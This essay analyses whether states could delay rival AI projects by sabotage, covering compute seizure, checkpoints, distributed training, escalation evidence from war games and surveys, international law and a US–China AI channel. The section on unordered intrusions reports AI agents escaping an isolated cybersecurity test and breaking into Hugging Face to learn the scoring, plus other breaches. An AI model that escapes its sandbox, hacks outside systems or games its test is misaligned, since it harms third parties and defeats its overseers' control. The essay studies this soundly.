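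An attack could leave a project with more compute for research than it had before. If a developer used 15% of the country's compute and spent half of that on research, it had 7.5% for research before the attack. If the attack destroyed 90% of the country's compute and the government gave the developer nine-tenths of what remained, the developer would have 9% of the original total. The attacker would have to destroy about 92% to keep the project from gaining research compute.

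The table gives the delay in years, using the first formula and $g = 2.6$, for a developer that used 15% of the country's compute and for one that used 40%.

| Share destroyed | No seizure | Seizure, developer used 15% | Seizure, developer used 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 | None | 0.8 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The third column may describe the present, and the fourth may describe the near future. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI together hold 20% of the world's compute, and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80% within five years. That would leave much less compute outside the two companies to seize.

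A seizure would be simpler in that the government would have to deal with only a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. Using the chips would be harder, because an attacker would start with the biggest and newest sites. The surviving chips would be scattered and of several incompatible types, and engineers would have to adapt their software to each type. The businesses that had been using those chips would lose their AI services, perhaps in the middle of a war.

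China may have less to gain from this move because it may already have concentrated its chips. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Washington think tank CSIS predicts that China will probably gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one of its developers can keep up with American ones. That would help China compete, but it would leave a smaller reserve to draw on after an attack and give the attacker fewer sites to hit.

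### What survives the loss of a building

All these calculations measure an AI project only by how many chips it has, but a developer that lost a building would still have whatever it had copied elsewhere, including finished models.

Developers already save an unfinished model at regular intervals during training. Each saved version, called a checkpoint, holds the current weights and the other numbers the training software needs to continue. Meta's training of Llama 3 was interrupted 419 times, but its chips still did useful work more than 90% of the time. Including planned maintenance, the average interruption delayed training by less than 20 minutes. Only three interruptions required significant work by engineers, and software handled the rest.

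That record is from 2024 and covers faults in single parts, so it doesn't show that a run could survive the loss of its whole site. To resume after such a loss, the developer would need a checkpoint stored somewhere else. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might take up 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send in about three hours. Copying one every day would cost little compared with the billions the project spends on chips.

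Suppose an attack destroyed a site on day 45 of a 60-day run, and the last saved copy was a day old. Sixteen days of work would remain. If the developer could only get a site a quarter as large, that work would take 64 days, and the run would finish 49 days late. Setting up the new site would add to the delay, and the choice of buildings would be limited, given Help Net Security's point about older data centres. Still, the delay would be far shorter than the time needed to replace the destroyed site.

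Finished models are even easier to keep, and a developer that lost one might be able to use a stolen model instead. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even if its own industry couldn't keep up. A Chinese developer that lost its data centres could in principle do this too, but it would still need chips to run the stolen model.

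Algorithms and staff would mostly survive too, unless the attacker set out to kill researchers. A team that still has its experiment records knows which methods failed, so it can rebuild with less compute than it first used. The formulas above do not include this reduction.

Part of the workforce is becoming more vulnerable, though. If AI systems do a large share of the research, as Anthropic says they now do, a project that loses its chips also loses many of its researchers until it can run them elsewhere. An attack on a fully automated project might stop almost all work at first. But once the project had chips again, it could restore its whole workforce from a file, which is impossible with human researchers.

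### Training across distant sites

A developer could also spread training across several sites so that losing one building would cause little delay, but communication between the sites could slow the training. Chips ordinarily combine their results after every training step, and a step may take only a few seconds. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one exchange between two sites would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. If a step took 10 seconds, the chips would spend 94% of their time waiting.

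Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If they combined them every 100 steps, the chips in this example would wait only 14% of the time, and less if they kept working during the exchange. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that such a method cut the bandwidth needed about 100-fold, with little loss of quality, for models with billions of weights. In May 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect released a model with 32 billion weights after further training on computers scattered around the world. These models were much smaller than frontier ones. Microsoft is trying to link sites at closer to frontier scale, with faster connections. In November 2025, it described a dedicated network joining its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same job.

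If a training run is spread evenly over $n$ sites and an attack destroys $k$ of them, the remaining work takes $n/(n-k)$ times as long. Losing three of ten sites would make it take 43% longer, and losing the only site would stop it. Smaller sites are also harder to find.

Dispersal has drawbacks even without an attack. The developer has to guard more buildings and trust more people, and a saboteur who corrupted the work at one site could spread errors to the others every time the sites combined their results. The developer would also have to disperse the project from the start, because a training method that works across ten sites needs testing before anyone relies on it in a crisis.

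### Going underground

Burying data centres is a slower form of protection. Supporters of MAIM argue that the buildings are too big and too hot to bury easily. If it took three to five times as long as ordinary construction, a site that now takes two years would take six to ten. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a site designed to match the record in two years would have about one twenty-eighth of the record capacity if burying it delayed its opening by four years. The trend probably won't last that long, but the delay would still be a serious disadvantage for a developer in a close race. The power lines and cooling equipment would also need protection, since the chips can't run without them.

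A government could limit the delay by burying only part of its compute. If it protected a tenth, an attack on the rest could destroy at most 90% of the total. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the longest delay in the first table would fall from 4.8 years to 2.4. It would be shorter still if the government gave the protected chips to one project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes sabotaging a destabilising AI project as relatively easy. It is plausible that an attacker could easily damage a project, but much less convincing that it could easily stop a determined state from finishing one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. The longest delays in this section depend on crippling chip production and repeatedly destroying new data centres for years. An attacker that stopped after the first night would probably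 delay the project by months, and its rival would learn to spread its next project across more than one site.

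## Evidence on escalation and the means of containing it

A state that kept attacking a rival's AI project for years would give the rival many chances to respond. No state is known to have sabotaged another's training run, so the closest evidence comes from war games, the history of hacking between rival states, and surveys about cyberattacks. Most of it suggests that states respond to cyberattacks with restraint, but it mainly concerns attacks that frightened the victim far less than losing a race to superintelligence might.

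### Public support for hitting back

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans to read about an invented attack on critical infrastructure. Some read about a cyberattack, others about air strikes or a nuclear attack. The researchers also varied the consequences to compare attacks that did the same harm by different means. They report in Good Authority that when the attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents would retaliate with air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear.

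Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may have struggled to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, since none ever had. It is also harder to identify a hacker than a bomber, and deaths from a failed water supply would come days after the attack. Whatever the reason, people seem to treat hacking and bombing differently. Still, 42% is a lot of support for bombing another country, and public opinion might not do much to stop a president who wanted to do so.

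Deaths also affect how strongly people want to retaliate. Hedgecock and Sukin note in *Responding to Uncertainty* that earlier studies found support for retaliation when a cyberattack caused casualties, but that people preferred restraint when a foreign state interfered in an election. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) varied several features of an attack at once and found that Americans favoured retaliation in kind and were more willing to escalate as damage and deaths increased.

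Spoiling a training run would kill nobody. The nearest example may be the SolarWinds hack, a huge Russian spying operation that came to light in 2020. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* describes a poll that asked 2,500 Americans how to respond: 42% preferred sanctions, 42% preferred cyber or physical retaliation, 9% preferred a public denunciation and 6% opposed any response. If Americans saw sabotage of a training run in the same way, their president would face little pressure to go to war over it. The pressure could be much greater if the attack also shut down hospitals that used the same data centre.

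All these respondents were American, so their answers are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would react. Public opinion also cannot affect the response to an attack that the victim's government keeps secret.

### What players do with a secret way in

War games put people closer to the actual decision. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game run with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites that included Harvard, the Naval War College and a nuclear weapons laboratory. Each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In one scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took over the region. In a more intense one, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

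The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams had only an exploit, a secret way into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably prevent the neighbour from launching. Others had only a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour had the same access to their system. Some had both, and some had neither.

| Briefing | On nuclear alert, milder scenario | Used nuclear weapons, more intense scenario |
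|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the more intense one, every team that used them had the exploit. With about 28 teams per briefing, the percentages imply that about nine teams used them, and chance alone would put all nine in the half with the exploit only about once in 700 tries. The difference in nuclear alerts is less reliable, since a gap of about 12 percentage points could easily arise by chance with this many teams.

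In the more intense scenario, 48% of players whose teams had only the vulnerability said it made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, often because they doubted the weapons would work. Many strategists would have expected vulnerable teams to strike early out of fear instead. Some vulnerable teams did, however, make an accidental war more likely by letting lower-level commanders decide on a nuclear launch or planning to automate it, so that they could still retaliate.

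These results are a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because sabotage at short notice would depend on access gained in advance, and the teams with that kind of access made the riskiest choices in the game. Of the teams with only the exploit, 45% used cyber weapons in the milder scenario. They did not know how long their access would last, which gave them a reason to use it early. A state with access to an AI developer's frequently changing software would be in the same position.

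The comparison is limited because the game's exploit offered a way to disarm a nuclear rival, whereas access to a training cluster would not affect the rival's missiles. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit more powerful than any real one is likely to be. The teams responded to a scripted crisis without a live opponent, so the results do not show how two sides might provoke each other over several rounds.

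### Games about AI

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on a board game about the AI race in which teams play governments and technology companies. The game's developers found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The prediction that a trailing state might attack therefore doesn't depend entirely on the payoffs a theorist chooses for a model. But "sometimes" could mean one game in three or one in thirty, and people playing a game about a race may behave more competitively than a real cabinet would.

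Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarise six runs of a RAND exercise closer to the present question. Participants played senior American officials who learned that China had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later in the exercise, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI itself and asked for government support.

Participants' willingness to take drastic action depended mostly on whether they thought reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China, and they wanted the government to respond so quickly that it would have to bypass its usual procedures. Participants more worried about AI's dangers to humanity tended to favour an understanding with China, even if the United States lost some of its lead.

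The usual procedures help prevent a rash attack because they give lawyers, diplomats and intelligence analysts a chance to object. If the most alarmed officials also want to skip these procedures, the others may not get that chance. Predd and colleagues describe which way participants leaned but don't count how many favoured sabotage, so the exercise can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack.

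The Chinese side is even harder to simulate. In a crisis game described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. An AI agent played Beijing in a July 2026 exercise on cyber threats for members of two congressional committees, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Neither Western players nor an AI agent can reliably show how China's leaders would behave if they thought their country's survival was at stake.

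### The record between rival states

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled a data set of publicly known cyber operations between rival states and found little sign that such operations lead to escalation. Valeriano and Jensen reach the same conclusion in a paper for the Cato Institute, and add that the operations haven't been especially effective. "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them," they write (quoted in Marks 2019, *The Cybersecurity 202*).

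The United States took a Russian propaganda operation offline on the day of its 2018 elections. Marks found no evidence that this discouraged Russia from further cyberattacks.

These operations rarely escalate, perhaps partly because they are ineffective. Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham note in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) that, according to other scholars, most cyberattacks aren't destructive enough to make a crisis worse. If so, a sabotage campaign that hurt a rival enough to deter it would be unlike the operations on record and might be much more provocative.

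Even if none of the 200 operations in a data set had led to a war, the true chance per operation could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. Ten operations at that rate would carry a 14% chance of at least one war. Governments also chose the recorded operations partly because they expected to get away with them, so operations they considered riskier would probably turn out worse.

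Cyber operations may help calm a crisis, because they let a leader respond without bombing anything. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, call this an "offramp". In a survey experiment with 800 people reported by The Monkey Cage, 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% wanted a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted more aggressive action.

The main objection is that this experience comes from calmer times. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that there is no record of cyber operations in a crisis between two nuclear powers of similar strength. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber restraint depends on circumstances and could disappear quickly if those changed, and that the same capabilities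 could then invite a war.

### Why restraint could fail over AI

Most victims of hacking have time to decide how to respond. If Russian spies are reading a department's emails, the department can cut off their access, and the government can take several months to choose its response. A government might feel that it could not wait that long if it thought a rival was a few weeks from dominating it permanently, or that it was itself a few weeks from preventing this.

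It would probably also be very unsure what was happening. In a collection with colleagues, Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period before AGI in which nobody can tell how far anyone has got, because that makes miscalculation more likely. She concludes that faster development might improve stability. If she is right, successful sabotage would prolong this dangerous ambiguity by delaying AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja want to use the delay to negotiate verification, so whether it helps depends partly on whether the two sides talk.

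Spying can be mistaken for preparation for sabotage, because the access needed to copy files is often enough to corrupt them. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* examines the danger that a state in a crisis discovers an intruder, assumes that an attack is coming and strikes first. The greatest concern is an intrusion into nuclear command systems. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, by James Acton, lists other ways a state could make this mistake, such as when malware accidentally spreads from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones.

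An AI developer's network does not control nuclear weapons, so misreading the purpose of a cyberattack on it should be less dangerous than misreading one on a nuclear command network. That would change if the armed forces came to depend on the developer's models for planning or intelligence. Malware meant to slow down research might then look like an attempt to blind them before a war. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that entangled and complex networks make unintended escalation more likely, while highly centralised ones give an enemy more reason to attack deliberately. A government that dispersed its AI projects among commercial data centres might therefore make a deliberate attack less likely but unintended escalation more likely.

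The attack might also affect people who have nothing to do with AI, as the Ukrainian strikes on Yandex did. An American cloud region used to train a model might also hold hospital records or run payment systems. If an outage killed patients, the attacker's claim that it only meant to stop a training run would probably do little to calm the country it attacked.

Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the other's AI programme hard enough without nuclear weapons. If a limited attack is unlikely to work, a frightened leader might either give up the idea or choose a much bigger attack. The survey and game evidence is little help in predicting which.

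### Intrusions that no government ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from the internet. They found a way out and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into the site, according to CSIS. METR later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

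The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Meanwhile, Hugging Face could see only a large and skilful attack by an unknown party.

At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported another case, in which Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

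These agents caused no international crisis, but similar ones could. If they had broken into the network of a Chinese AI laboratory in the last week of a large training run, Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to an American company's computers and might have recognised its models. They would have had good evidence that the attack came from the United States, but no easy way to find out that nobody in the US government had ordered it. An American explanation that the software acted on its own would have been true, but a government that had ordered the attack would have given the same explanation.

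Doubt about who attacked reduces support for retaliation, at least among Americans. Ryan Shandler and his colleagues gave 2,025 people pairs of scenarios, as Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) explains. A typical pair might involve 70% certainty that China had attacked the United States and 40% certainty that Britain had. Respondents chose whether to retaliate and against whom. Their article, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), reports that support fell as certainty fell, but the effect also depended on the suspect and the respondent's political party. The United States and China regard each other as rivals, so they might not give each other the benefit of the doubt that they would give an ally.

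With AI agents, investigators have to establish that the damage was sabotage and not a fault, which country it came from, and whether that country's government ordered it. If they are 80% sure of each, assuming the earlier ones are true, they can be only 51% sure that retaliation would be justified. A leader told only that there was an 80% chance the sabotage came from China could easily be too confident in the case for retaliating.

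RAND has run an exercise on a more extreme version of this problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs in which players acting as senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such training seems more useful now than when the report came out, since officials who have practised with a case like this are more likely to ask whether anyone ordered the attack.

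### From a failed training run to a war

A suspected sabotage would have to pass through several decisions before it became a war. The table gives one plausible sequence.

| Decision by the victim | What could stop the escalation there |
|---|---|
| Treat the failure as sabotage | Engineers find a fault, or a backup makes the loss small |
| Blame a rival government | The evidence is weak, or it points to criminals or a company's AI agents |
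| Accuse the rival openly and impose sanctions | The rival explains itself in private and helps to investigate |
| Attack the rival's AI projects in return | Allies object, or the victim has no usable access to the rival's systems |
| Use bombs or missiles | Leaders fear a wider war, perhaps a nuclear one |

If each of the five decisions has a 50% chance of going the dangerous way, the chance that all five do is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 80% each, it is 33%. Belief that the stakes are existential could raise all five probabilities together, which makes it more dangerous than a single misjudgement. Repeated sabotage also raises the risk. Across ten incidents with about a 3% chance each, the chance that at least one escalates all the way is about 27%, and a deterrence arrangement that relies on repeated small attacks would create such incidents deliberately.

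States can also skip steps. A government already close to war over Taiwan might treat an unexplained outage at its largest data centre as the opening attack, without waiting for engineers to investigate. Escalation is easiest to stop before a public accusation, because a leader can drop a private suspicion without losing face. Later steps can also be reversed, as when the Soviet Union and China avoided full-scale war after deadly border clashes in 1969, but leaders would be running a much greater risk by then.

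### The law on force and on targets

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against other states. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto that. The other exception, in Article 51, is self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training an AI model isn't an armed attack.

Many governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test, from an American protest over a British raid in 1837, is that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. A state that believed a finished system was about to launch a devastating cyberattack might argue that the threat met this test. A half-finished training run clearly wouldn't meet it, so bombing one would almost certainly be illegal. The Security Council's unanimous condemnation of the Osirak raid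 fits this view.

The ban on threatening force also creates a problem for MAIM. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that a threat of force is unlawful if using that force in the same situation would be unlawful. A government that publicly threatened to bomb any fully automated AI project could therefore break the law even if it never attacked. It would have less trouble defending a vaguer threat, or one limited to cyber operations too mild to count as force.

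There is disagreement about which operations are that mild. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. The distinction matters because the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force justify self-defence, whereas the United States holds that any illegal use of force can justify it. Malware that destroyed chips would resemble Stuxnet. Malware that only falsified experiments, as fast16 did, might not count as force, although it could still violate the target's sovereignty.

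The law is clearer about runaway AI agents. A state generally isn't responsible for what a private company does unless it directed or controlled the conduct, or later adopted it as its own. But a state mustn't knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other states. If Beijing told Washington that an American company's agents were inside a Chinese network, Washington would have to act, and a quick response would also be the best evidence that it hadn't ordered the intrusion.

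Different rules apply once a war has begun. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts this basic definition. A data centre that processes images for an army can qualify, unlike one that serves only shops and schools. This is presumably why Russia's defence ministry claimed that Ukrainian sites were processing images for the army.

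Frontier AI sites are harder to classify because the same chips might serve commercial customers and help plan air strikes on the same day. If part of a site is a lawful target, the attacker must still call off the attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The protocol also covers an object's intended future use, so an attacker could argue that a model in training was meant for weapons. It would need evidence of that intention, though, because if the possibility that a powerful model might help an army were enough, nearly every large data centre would be a target.

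### Official positions and the US–China channel

Official American policy treats AI as a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the government's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. It also cites a commission that advises Congress on China, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. A Chinese reader who believed AI could give one state a decisive advantage could find these documents threatening, even though neither proposes attacking a rival's project.

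CSIS says Xi Jinping cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order in a July 2026 speech. It reads the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in AI, but a bid to lead the world in setting AI rules could mean something much milder. Analysts who always choose the more alarming reading will make each side look more aggressive to the other. The angry reaction to the CNAS report came from Global Times, which often takes a harsher tone than Chinese diplomats do.

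The two governments also differ on the law. American officials have said since 2012 that a cyberattack can trigger the right of self-defence. China's foreign ministry urged caution about this in a 2021 position paper because it didn't want states to turn cyberspace into a battlefield. But both governments supported a voluntary UN norm in 2015 against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public in another country. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement addresses the most alarming thing that vulnerable teams did in Schneider's game.

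The newest agreement is more directly about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune. The two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November.

A channel would help most with the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face. An American official could tell Beijing within hours that a company had lost control of its agents, say which systems they had reached and offer the technical records. Beijing could then check part of this account against its own logs. American companies would have to report such accidents to their government immediately, but OpenAI took a week to realise what its agents had done.

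A communication channel would be less useful in cases of deliberate sabotage, because the guilty side would deny it, but governments could still use it to send a warning. In October 2016, the Obama administration used a link to Moscow, built to reduce the risk of nuclear war, to complain about Russian interference in the American election. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call.
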